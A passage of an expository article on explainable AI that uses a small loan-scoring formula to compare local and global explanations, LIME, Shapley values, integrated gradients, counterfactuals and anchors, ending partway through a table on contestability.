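# Explaining individual AI outputs to the people who need the explanation, and how this differs from understanding the whole model

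## Explaining one output and understanding a whole model

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research on giving people reasons for what an AI system does. Much of it starts from cases such as a bank's scoring model turning down a loan. The applicant asks why, while an auditor asks how the model treats everyone who applies. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, uses lending to separate the question of why one person's application failed from the question of what information anyone needs to get a loan. The applicant wants a local explanation, an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input, while the auditor wants a global explanation, an account of how the model behaves across all the inputs it may receive.

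The applicant and the auditor can't easily use each other's explanations. Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that refused applicants see only their own outcome. One refusal doesn't show how often the lender refuses, for example, women or older people, so the applicant can't notice that a rule falls harder on one group. An auditor with a complete table of refusal rates may still be unable to tell this applicant what went wrong. The two also have different decisions to make. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed.

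### A loan model small enough to read

Take a lender whose whole model is one formula, with money in thousands:

score = income − debt × (1 + S)

S is 1 for a self-employed applicant and 0 for an employee. The lender approves any score of 20 or more. The applicant is self-employed, earns 40 and owes 15. The score is 40 − 15 × 2 = 10, so the lender refuses the application.

One correct explanation for the applicant is that debt counted twice, so the 15 owed took 30 points off the score. That isn't true of the model in general, which counts debt only once for employees. An employee with the same income and debt scores 40 − 15 = 25 and gets the loan. An accurate description of the model would have to say that debt counts twice for the self-employed. That condition is probably what an auditor would most want to know about, and nothing in the applicant's own file reveals it.

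Employment status works in much the same way. Being self-employed lowered this applicant's score by 15 points, but it would not lower the score of someone without debts, because S only multiplies debt. Ribeiro and colleagues note more generally that an input with a large effect across the model may not matter near a particular case, and vice versa.

### One definition, two regions

A single definition can cover both kinds of explanation. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, used short sets of logical rules to imitate neural networks that predict which recipes a person prefers. They write f for the opaque model and T for a simple candidate that imitates it. They then fix a region A of possible inputs, a measure L(T, f, A) of how badly T imitates f there, and a measure Ω(T) of how complicated T is, such as its number of rules. T explains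 f on A if

L(T, f, A) ≤ inf L(T′, f, A) + ε  and  Ω(T) ≤ κ.

In words, T's error on the region is within a tolerance ε of the lowest error that any candidate T′ can reach there, and T's complexity is at most a limit κ. For a local explanation, the region is the ball of all inputs x whose distance d(x, x*) from the input in question, x*, is at most a radius r. For a global explanation, it is the whole region where people intend to use the model.

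Near the refused applicant, the rule income − 2 × debt does this perfectly. It gives every self-employed person's exact score, so its error is zero on a ball that contains only self-employed people. Across all the lender's clients, it is wrong for every employee with debts, by the full amount of the debt. But someone has to choose how far the ball reaches. The definition needs a distance, and nothing about the lender's model determines how far a self-employed person is from an employee with identical finances. If an analyst treats that difference as small, the ball will include employees, and the rule will no longer be exact even locally.

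The error condition also only compares T with its rivals, so T can meet it and still fit the model badly. Suppose the candidate rules can use only income and debt, and half of all applicants are self-employed, regardless of their finances. The global rule with the lowest squared error then counts debt one and a half times. This rule gets the score wrong for everyone who owes money. It gives an employee with income 40 and debt 15 a score of 17.5, which means refusal, although the lender approves the application. Anyone who provides an explanation should therefore also report its error. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well their method's simple rule matches the model around the case and showing the user that estimate.

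They also say that an explanation that matches the model near one input may fail elsewhere, while one that matched it everywhere would match it near each input. The second claim is true of a perfect match but can be false of one that is only good. Suppose only one applicant in ten is self-employed, and an auditor summarises the model as income − debt. The summary gives the model's decision for every employee, and so for at least 90% of applicants, but it scores the refused applicant at 25, which would mean approval.

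### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

The loan formula needs no separate explanation because it is transparent in the strictest sense that Lipton (2016) considers in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. In this sense, a model is transparent if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step in reasonable time. For the loan formula, the steps are an addition, a multiplication and a subtraction. Other senses on Lipton's list require that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning, or that people understand the procedure that trained it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models along these lines, and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them readable in the strict sense. The cap is necessary because a model with a familiar form can still be hard to follow. Lipton argues that a linear formula with a huge number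 of inputs, or a very deep tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Nobody can read larger models the way they can read the loan formula, partly because of the models' size and partly because inputs modify each other's effects. The loan formula has only one such interaction, between debt and employment, and one added condition accounts for it. Twenty yes-or-no inputs that all modify one another give more than a million combinations. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that inspecting them does not help. They borrow an early example from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, who described a real creditor's scoring table in 1980. An applicant who had lived at one address for under six months got 39 points. A longer stay lowered this to 30, then to 27 after a year and a half, and the score did not return to 39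 until seven and a half years had passed. A reader of that table could at least see what each entry referred to, which is not possible with the numbers inside a neural network. Demichelis gives the example of 0.42 at neuron 456, which means nothing to anyone who looks at it. Researchers have to run experiments on the network to find out what such numbers represent, if anything, like the experiments behind the attribution graphs that trace how a language model reached one answer.

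When a model is not readable by itself, people use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the output afterwards. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple formula around one input, and Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs. Human decision-makers are not obviously better at explaining their decisions. The textbook chapter *Explainability* observes that a judge who assesses a defendant's risk without any tool could name some of the considerations, but would probably be unable to reconstruct how much weight each one had, and would offer a justification composed afterwards.

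Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the whole practice of post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. This argument is strong against global explanations but weaker against local ones. The rule income − 2 × debt is simpler than the lender's formula and exactly right for every self-employed applicant. It is wrong for some other applicants, but not for the one who asked. However, the applicant cannot check this without access to the model. This is closer to Rudin's practical worry that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, nobody knows whether a given case belongs to the other 10%.

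Rudin would prefer that courts and lenders use readable models from the start, and finds that these often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data is a table of meaningful inputs. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes are just as accurate.

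### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can fail without its reader noticing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that researchers had often conflated. A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the output. A plausible one convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "Self-employed income is irregular, so we counted only part of yours." Most people would believe this, but the formula counts all of a self-employed applicant's income and doubles their debt. If the letter were right, a self-employed person with no debts would score lower than a debt-free employee with the same income, but the two score the same. The letter might also lead the applicant to collect proof of steady earnings, which the formula doesn't use.

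Jacovi and Goldberg describe how a system could mass-produce such letters. A developer trains a second program on human-written explanations, and it learns to produce text that reads like them, but the text may have nothing to do with the first program's computation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for instance, a judge relies on it.

Asking people to rate explanations will not reveal which ones are unfaithful, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions will not reveal this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting does not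 reflect how the model works.

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts new arrests from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A rule based on race could reproduce most of the predictions, even though the model doesn't use race directly. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin says COMPAS may use race only through those correlations, but outsiders can't inspect the model to check because it is proprietary.

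Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same suspicion to models reputed to be readable. Many researchers took attention weights, the numbers some language networks use to weigh one word against another, as a built-in explanation, until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. They do not expect any explanation to be completely faithful, because an explanation leaves things out and so must deviate from the model on some inputs. They propose grading faithfulness instead, by model and task or by region of the input space, down to single inputs. That suits the loan case, where one rule is perfect for the self-employed and useless for employees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view and argues that a check must also be able to refute the explanation, as the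 debt-free applicant refutes the lender's letter.

### Where the demand for explanations came from

People had a right to reasons for single credit decisions long before machine learning came into wide use. In the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, the US Congress entitled refused applicants to a statement of the "specific reasons", starting in 1977. Computer scientists also took up explanation in the 1970s. MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections, applied rules that people had written by hand, and *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* traces its explanations back to a debugging command. Edward Shortliffe had added the command to display the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP, and the team realised that an English version would give a physician part of the justification. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*,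 expected both experts and non-experts to accept such a program more readily if it could explain its actions. However, a single rule did not show the overall reasoning, and Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) noted that a user who wanted this had to request a display of all the rules that MYCIN used. Neural networks made the problem much harder because they have no hand-written rules to display. In 2015 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, drew up a programme on explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give its aim as systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) listed the questions those users have, including both "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?"

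## Dividing credit for an output among its inputs

One way to answer the refused applicant is to assign each input a number, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) counts attributions among the main ways people now deal with complex predictive models. The applicant would get three numbers, for income, debt and self-employment. Different methods may give numbers that differ in size, order and even sign.

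### LIME

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs no access to the inside of the model. It runs the model on many altered copies of the input. For a text, the copies lack some of the words; for a photograph, some patches are grey; for a table of figures, a common choice is to add random noise. LIME then weights each copy z by its closeness to the original input x*:

π(z) = exp(−d(x*, z)² / σ²)

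Here d is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally, LIME looks for a simple model T that imitates the original model f on the weighted copies, by minimising

Σ π(z) (f(z) − T(z))² + Ω(T).

The sum is T's squared error, in which close copies count most, and Ω(T) is T's complexity, as before. Ribeiro and colleagues made T a weighted sum of at most K inputs. One regression picks the inputs and another sets their weights, and these weights are the explanation. A laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 copies.

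Someone applying LIME to the loan model could vary income and debt around the applicant's figures and make half of the copies employees. If each employee counts a ninth as much as a self-employed copy, T subtracts 1.9 points for every thousand owed, close to the lender's 2. If both count equally, T subtracts 1.5, as the best global rule did. The width σ sets this weighting and therefore how local the explanation is.

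Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. A model may behave so irregularly around the input that no weighted sum imitates it well. The pieces that LIME switches on and off may also fail to isolate the feature the model relies on. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal why, since every patch has the sepia tone.

### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. To explain a model, researchers treat the inputs as the players and the output as the payoff. They also need a baseline, a reference case to compare with. Suppose the baseline is an employee with an income of 50, a debt of 10 and a score of 40. The refused applicant scored 10, so there are −30 points to divide among the inputs.

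One can turn the employee into the applicant by changing one input at a time. Lowering income from 50 to 40 always subtracts 10 points. Raising debt from 10 to 15 subtracts 5 points if the person is an employee, but 10 if the person is self-employed. Becoming self-employed subtracts 10 points if the debt is 10, and 15 if it is 15. The order matters because the formula multiplies debt by employment status. Shapley's rule averages each input's effect over every order, which gives −10 for income, −7.5 for debt and −12.5 for self-employment.

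In general, for a set N of n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every group C of inputs that leaves out i. In the loan case, v(C) is the score of someone who has the applicant's values for the inputs in C and the employee's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

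Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this rule into a widely used family of methods called SHAP. They considered all explanations that add up one number per input, and proved that only the Shapley values have three properties together:

- *Local accuracy.* The attributions and the baseline output add up to the model's output, as 40 − 10 − 7.5 − 12.5 = 10 does here.
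- *Missingness.* An input that is absent from the case gets zero.
- *Consistency.* If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

They also found that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if one replaces its closeness weights with weights that depend only on how many inputs a copy retains. This version, Kernel SHAP, can work from a sample of the possible groups of inputs. An exact calculation needs all the groups, eight for the loan model but over a million for a model with twenty inputs. A much faster exact algorithm exists for models made of decision trees.

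The three properties have helped persuade people to use the method. *SHARC* (Vadrevu, 2026) recommends SHAP for auditing how much capital a bank must hold, partly because it leaves no part of the figure unexplained. SHAP does guarantee this, but the guarantee holds whichever baseline is chosen.

### One applicant, several correct answers

The attributions change when the applicant is compared with a self-employed person who earns 30 and owes 10. That person also scores 10, so the attributions must sum to zero. The applicant's higher income now adds 10 points, so its attribution has changed sign, and the larger debt removes 10. Self-employment, which previously had the largest attribution, gets zero because both people are self-employed.

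Both sets of numbers are correct. One explains why the applicant did worse than an employee, and the other why the applicant did no better than a self-employed person with a lower income. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a variant that draws baselines from a population, instead of using a single person, and averages the results. If half the draws are the employee and half are the self-employed person, income gets zero credit, although it made a difference of 10 points in each comparison.

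The division of credit also depends on which output is being explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important input and the signs of the inputs' contributions can change when one explains a model's yes-or-no decision instead of its probability. The loan model behaves this way. Starting from the employee, any one or two of the three changes leave the score at 20 or above, so the loan is still approved. Only all three together produce a refusal, so the three inputs share the blame equally.

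| What is explained | Income | Debt | Self-employment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, compared with the employee | −10 | −7.5 | −12.5 | −30 |
| Score, compared with the self-employed person | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, compared with an even mix of the two | 0 | −8.75 | −6.25 | −15 |
| Approval (1) or refusal (0), compared with the employee | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |

### What it means for an input to be absent

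The loan calculations replace an absent input with the baseline person's value. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP instead takes the model's average output over all the people who have the same values for the inputs that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give credit to inputs the model never uses. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but the other seven still received attributions.

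Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, trace the problem to correlation. They imagine a removal company whose model hires every man and ignores lifting ability. All the good lifters in the company's data are men, so if a candidate lifts well, one can infer that he is a man and that the model will hire him. For such a candidate, the conditional calculation credits sex and lifting with 0.05 each. Kernel SHAP, which fills in absent inputs without regard to the ones present, credits sex with 0.10 and lifting with nothing. An auditor who saw only the conditional figures would underestimate how much the model relies on sex.

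Both calculations follow Shapley's rule exactly but use different versions of v, the function that the rule takes as given. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the proof of uniqueness therefore settles very little. The conditional version measures what an observer would learn about the output from an input, while Kernel SHAP's version measures what the model does with the input, which is usually what matters to an applicant. But because Kernel SHAP's version ignores correlations, it creates people who could not exist, such as a twenty-year-old who has held an account for thirty years, and the model was not trained on such cases. Sarpong and Commey still recommend Kernel SHAP's version as the default for tabular data, with the conditional one as a supplement where the correlations are meaningful.

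### Gradients and integrated gradients

An image may contain tens of thousands of pixels, so trying out groups of inputs is slow. Gradients are faster to compute. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly, and the software that trains neural networks already computes gradients. For the refused applicant, the gradients are 1 for income, −2 for debt and −15 for self-employment, treating employment status as if it could vary continuously. Some analysts multiply each gradient by the value of the input, which gives 40, −30 and −15. This reverses the ranking by size, moving self-employment from first to last.

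Gradients also fail to assign credit wherever the output is flat. A small change to any of the applicant's inputs would leave the refusal in place, so every gradient of the decision is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a small network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though that input is responsible for the whole output.

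Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient of F with respect to input i along that path, and the formula multiplies it by the change in input i from its baseline value. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. They depend only on the function the network computes, so two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions even if their internal structures differ. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations of the network are enough to approximate the integral.

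The average gradient for debt between the employee and the applicant is −1.5, and debt rises by 5, so its attribution is −7.5. All three attributions match the Shapley values, but the two methods don't agree for every model. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, because the smaller number determines the output along the entire line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each number half. The researchers prefer integrated gradients on other grounds, but they admit that the choice between these two results is somewhat subjective.

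The result again depends heavily on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image for object recognition, but the formula then gives zero credit to every black pixel, because its value matches the baseline. A black cat's fur would get no credit even if the model used it to recognise the cat. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and favour a blurred or average one. But an average baseline gives no credit to inputs at their average value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates this for Shapley values with a person of average height and weight, for whom both inputs get zero.

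### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal where one explanation counted bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against.

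The team then measured disagreement among six methods on four datasets. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. For one dataset, the team used them to explain a neural network trained on seven facts about each of several thousand criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants. Agreement was generally lower on German loan data, which had twenty inputs. On news articles, the team compared each method's top eleven words, and for most pairs fewer than a tenth of the words held the same rank in both lists.

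For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when the inputs were patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which work on single pixels, was only 0.001.

In a further study, 25 academics and industry practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition, which favors plausible explanations. Krishna and colleagues also report that in 86% of responses, participants relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or had no way to resolve such conflicts at work, while just 14% suggested measuring faithfulness. These figures come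 from only 14 people.

More recent work finds that explanations can vary even when the method stays the same. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies models that detect floods in radar images, and examines how one method's results change depending on how it alters the image. The paper also warns that explanations can agree and all be wrong.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models that make the same prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of these pairs differed on at least one of their three most important inputs, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. In one comparison, sex was among the top three for a logistic regression but not for a model built from decision trees. Such disagreement isn't necessarily an error. If a rival lender subtracted twice the debt from everyone's income, it would also give the refused applicant 10 points,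 but self-employment would correctly get zero against any baseline. The applicant's explanation then depends on which of two equally good models the lender happened to choose.

### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

Those disagreements arise without anyone trying to mislead, but explanations can also be manipulated deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) asked whether a dishonest company could get a discriminatory model past a regulator who can run the model but not inspect its internals. They exploited the unrealistic altered copies of an input that both methods create. Their program guesses whether each input describes a real person or is an altered copy, then applies a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless one to the copies.

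They tested this on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory rules used only race for the defendants and communities, and only gender for the loan applicants. The harmless rule used a decoy, which for the loans was repayment size relative to income.

LIME ranked the decoy first for every test case among the defendants and communities, and for 91% of the loan applicants. Against SHAP, the trick kept the sensitive input out of first place for all communities, 84% of defendants and 85% of loan applicants. With two decoys, those rates fell to 71% for communities and 67% for defendants. SHAP's attributions must add up to the output, and Slack and colleagues think this spreads the credit across inputs when no single one stands out.

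The programs designed to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions about real people as the openly discriminatory rule, but those designed to fool SHAP matched it in only 75% to 91% of cases. A company would also need to know which method the regulator uses, since the programs designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Researchers were still working on defences when *SHLIME* (2025) returned to the same experiments. The obvious defence is to use only realistic copies, as the conditional version of SHAP tries to do, but that version can credit inputs the model doesn't use. An auditor has to risk either being fooled or crediting unused inputs, or else ask to see the model.

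### Attributing a language model's answer to its prompt

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. We can therefore treat each token as a separate prediction and compute attributions for it. The usual approach then adds up the direct influence of each prompt token on the answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this leaves out the influence a prompt token has through text the model wrote earlier.

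Suppose a lender's prompt states an applicant's employment status and income, and the model writes "debt counts double" and then "refuse". Employment status accounts for 80% of the influence on the intermediate sentence, and income for 20%. Of the influence on the word "refuse", 10% comes directly from status, 30% directly from income and 60% from the intermediate sentence. If we count only direct influence, income has three times as much influence as status. If we also divide the intermediate sentence's share between the two inputs, status gets 10% + 0.80 × 60% = 58% and income gets 30% + 0.20 × 60% = 42%.

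Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, does this for every path through the text. They tested it on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters, using tasks that required several reasoning steps. It improved existing methods' scores for faithfulness and for finding the relevant parts of the prompt, with average gains of up to 40%. The graph in their title connects only pieces of text, and they do not present it as a description of the model's internal computation. CAGE also sets negative influences to zero to keep the sums stable. A fact in the prompt that counted against refusal would disappear from the explanation, though the applicant might well want to know about it.

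Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, adapts LIME to models available only through an online service that returns text. The method alters the words of the prompt, measures how much the answers change, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for large language models as a largely open problem. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and it is unclear whether the unit to score should be a token, a phrase or a whole document.

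### What a stated question settles

Defenders of attributions reply that much of this disagreement is only apparent. Merrick and Taly point out that people explain things by contrast, as psychologists have long observed. The answers to "why did I score lower than that employee?" and "why did I score no higher than that self-employed person?" can differ without contradicting each other. They advise analysts to state the contrast first, choose baselines that fit it, and report the uncertainty from sampling. Sarpong and Commey add that dependence on a baseline is a fault only if the analyst conceals the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution. They want analysts to check that two methods explain the same output, treat absent inputs alike, use the same baseline and have run for long enough before declaring that they disagree.

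The reply explains part of what Krishna and colleagues measured. In their experiments with data on defendants, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in an input, whereas the second pair measures how much an input's value has added to or subtracted from the output. The loan model's gradients and products rank the inputs in opposite orders for the same reason, and neither ranking is wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly looks for regions of the input space in which different explanations agree. Among the self-employed alone, where debt always counts double, the order in which one changes the inputs does not matter.

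Even after the question is stated, integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the credit differently for the same output and baseline, as they do when the output is the smaller of two numbers. There is also no neutral way to choose the baseline, and the lender usually chooses it. A lender who compares every self-employed applicant with another self-employed person can truthfully report zero for self-employment each time, which hides the penalty without the trickery that Slack and colleagues needed. An auditor should therefore set the baseline or ask for several. Even then, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that there are limits to what such numbers can reveal about the model's behaviour on other inputs.

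A fully specified attribution is also easy to misread as advice. With the employee as the baseline, the applicant's debt has an attribution of −7.5, but paying it down from 15 to 10 would raise the score by 10. Self-employment has an attribution of −12.5, but taking a job at the same income would add 15.

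## Saying what would have changed the output

A lender can tell a refused applicant what would have led to approval, instead of dividing the blame for the refusal among the inputs. Suppose the applicant is self-employed, earns 40 and owes 15, which gives a score of 40 − 15 × 2 = 10, and approval requires 20. With an income of 50, the score would have been 50 − 30 = 20. With a debt of 10, it would have been 40 − 20 = 20. An employee with the same finances would have scored 25. Each of these facts is a counterfactual explanation, which states how a different input would have changed the output. All three are true, and none needs a baseline, because the comparison is with the applicant's own case.

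### The nearest input with a different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements for people affected by automated decisions. A lender can produce them without disclosing, or even understanding, how its model works inside, and the EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that describing the effect of different personal data could help to explain a credit decision. The method searches for an input x′ that is close to the actual input x and receives a desired output y′. It minimises

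λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the target, and the search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights, whereas this search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Researchers who attack image classifiers run much the same search to find tiny changes that make a model mislabel a photograph. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that x′ must be a possible case as well as a close one.

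What counts as close depends on d. They suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by how much that input usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the median distance between people's values and the middle value.

For the refused applicant, this choice decides which explanation the lender gives. If the lender adds up the changes in money, reducing debt by 5 is a smaller change than raising income by 10. If it adds up the squared changes, the nearest approval combines the two, with an income of 42 and a debt of 11. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 20 for incomes and 5 for debts. Under the suggested formula, the change in income counts as 10/20 = 0.5 and the change in debt as 5/5 = 1, so the lender cites income. If most applicants are employees, the median absolute deviation of employment status is zero, and the formula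 would divide by zero. Someone then has to pick a weight by hand, and that weight determines whether the applicant learns that self-employment mattered.

Repaying debt crosses the threshold with the smallest change in money, because each thousand repaid adds two points. Yet debt had the smallest Shapley value of the three inputs in the comparison with an employee who earns 50 and owes 10. These results differ because a Shapley value measures an input's share of the gap between two people's scores, while a counterfactual depends on how far an input must move to cross the threshold.

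Wachter and colleagues showed how the choice of distance measure affects explanations of a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They searched for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. One Black student had an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. When distance was measured by plain squared changes, the search raised the grade average to an impossible 5.3 and barely changed the exam score. The suggested formula instead left the grade average alone and raised the exam score to 33.5. Both answers also changed the student's race to white.

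The search changed race for both Black students and for none of the three white students. The Black students' explanations show that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that we can't infer from the white students' explanations that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual shows only some of the inputs an output depends on. This is one reason they recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals.

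### Rules that keep the outcome fixed

An anchor is a rule that fits the input and is nearly enough, by itself, to guarantee the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe a rule A with two numbers. If z is a randomly altered copy of the input x, then

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A ),
coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A ).

Precision is the chance that a copy fitting the rule gets the same output as the original, and coverage is the chance that a copy fits the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 95% and preferred the rule with the greatest coverage. Their search starts from an empty rule, which every copy fits, and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step and runs the model on extra copies when it's unclear which candidates are better. The searches took a few seconds to a few minutes,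 and *MAnchors* (2025) speeds them up by reusing earlier rules.

For the refused applicant, one anchor is "self-employed, earning under 50 and owing at least 15". Everyone who fits it scores below 20, so its precision is 100%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 copies fit, which makes its coverage 10%. Without the first condition, the rule also covers employees, and perhaps 300 copies fit. If the lender would approve 60 of those employees, precision falls to 240/300 = 80%, and the rule is no longer an anchor. The anchor mentions self-employment, which a counterfactual about debt leaves out.

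Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on models that predict which loans on the Lending Club website will go bad. One anchor was a credit score of 649 or less, which was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. When an anchor applied to a new applicant, it correctly predicted the model's output 97% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the model. LIME's weighted sums, applied to every applicant, were right 77% to 80% of the time. But the anchors applied to only 17% to 29% of applicants, and to only 1% to 7% of people in data about released prisoners.

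In a study with 26 students, those who had seen one anchor for an income-predicting model predicted its output in 43% of cases and were right every time. Those who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions in 89% of cases and were right 68% of the time. After a second explanation, the two groups were about equally accurate on that model.

Anchors work worst for inputs near the model's threshold. The model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age band and occupation. Such a rule applies to almost nobody else. An applicant who narrowly misses a loan may therefore get a rule that just repeats the details on their application form.

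### Recourse and contesting

An applicant who hears "you would have been approved if you had owed 10" can accept the refusal as correct, pay off 5 and apply again, which is called recourse. The applicant can also contest the refusal by replying that the debt was never 15, or that the lender shouldn't double it, and demanding that the lender reverse its decision.

Even for recourse, a counterfactual is incomplete advice. It changes some inputs and holds the rest fixed, but in practice inputs often change together. If the applicant became an employee by taking a job that paid 34, the score would be 34 − 15 = 19 and the lender would refuse again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes proposals to search instead for the easiest action that would work, using a causal model of how the inputs affect one another. The lender might also change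 its formula while the applicant is paying off the debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period.

Huang and Grote argue that one counterfactual can't be expected both to show a person how to get a different decision and to help them object to the one they got. Recourse requires inputs that the person can change, such as debt, but most of the inputs that a decision-maker must not use, such as race, sex or age, are ones the person can't easily change. An explanation chosen for its practical advice will therefore tend to omit what the person would need to object.

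### An error somewhere nearby

Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help with contesting as well. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that they offer little help, and that the same is true of LIME and anchors. They judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't observe this in advance, so it approves anyone whose chance of repayment exceeds some threshold. It also has to estimate that chance, using a model and whatever data it holds. A refusal can therefore go wrong at several points, which the researchers arrange in four levels:

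| Level, strongest first | What is wrong | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true data warranted approval | Corrected data, or equally good models that disagree |
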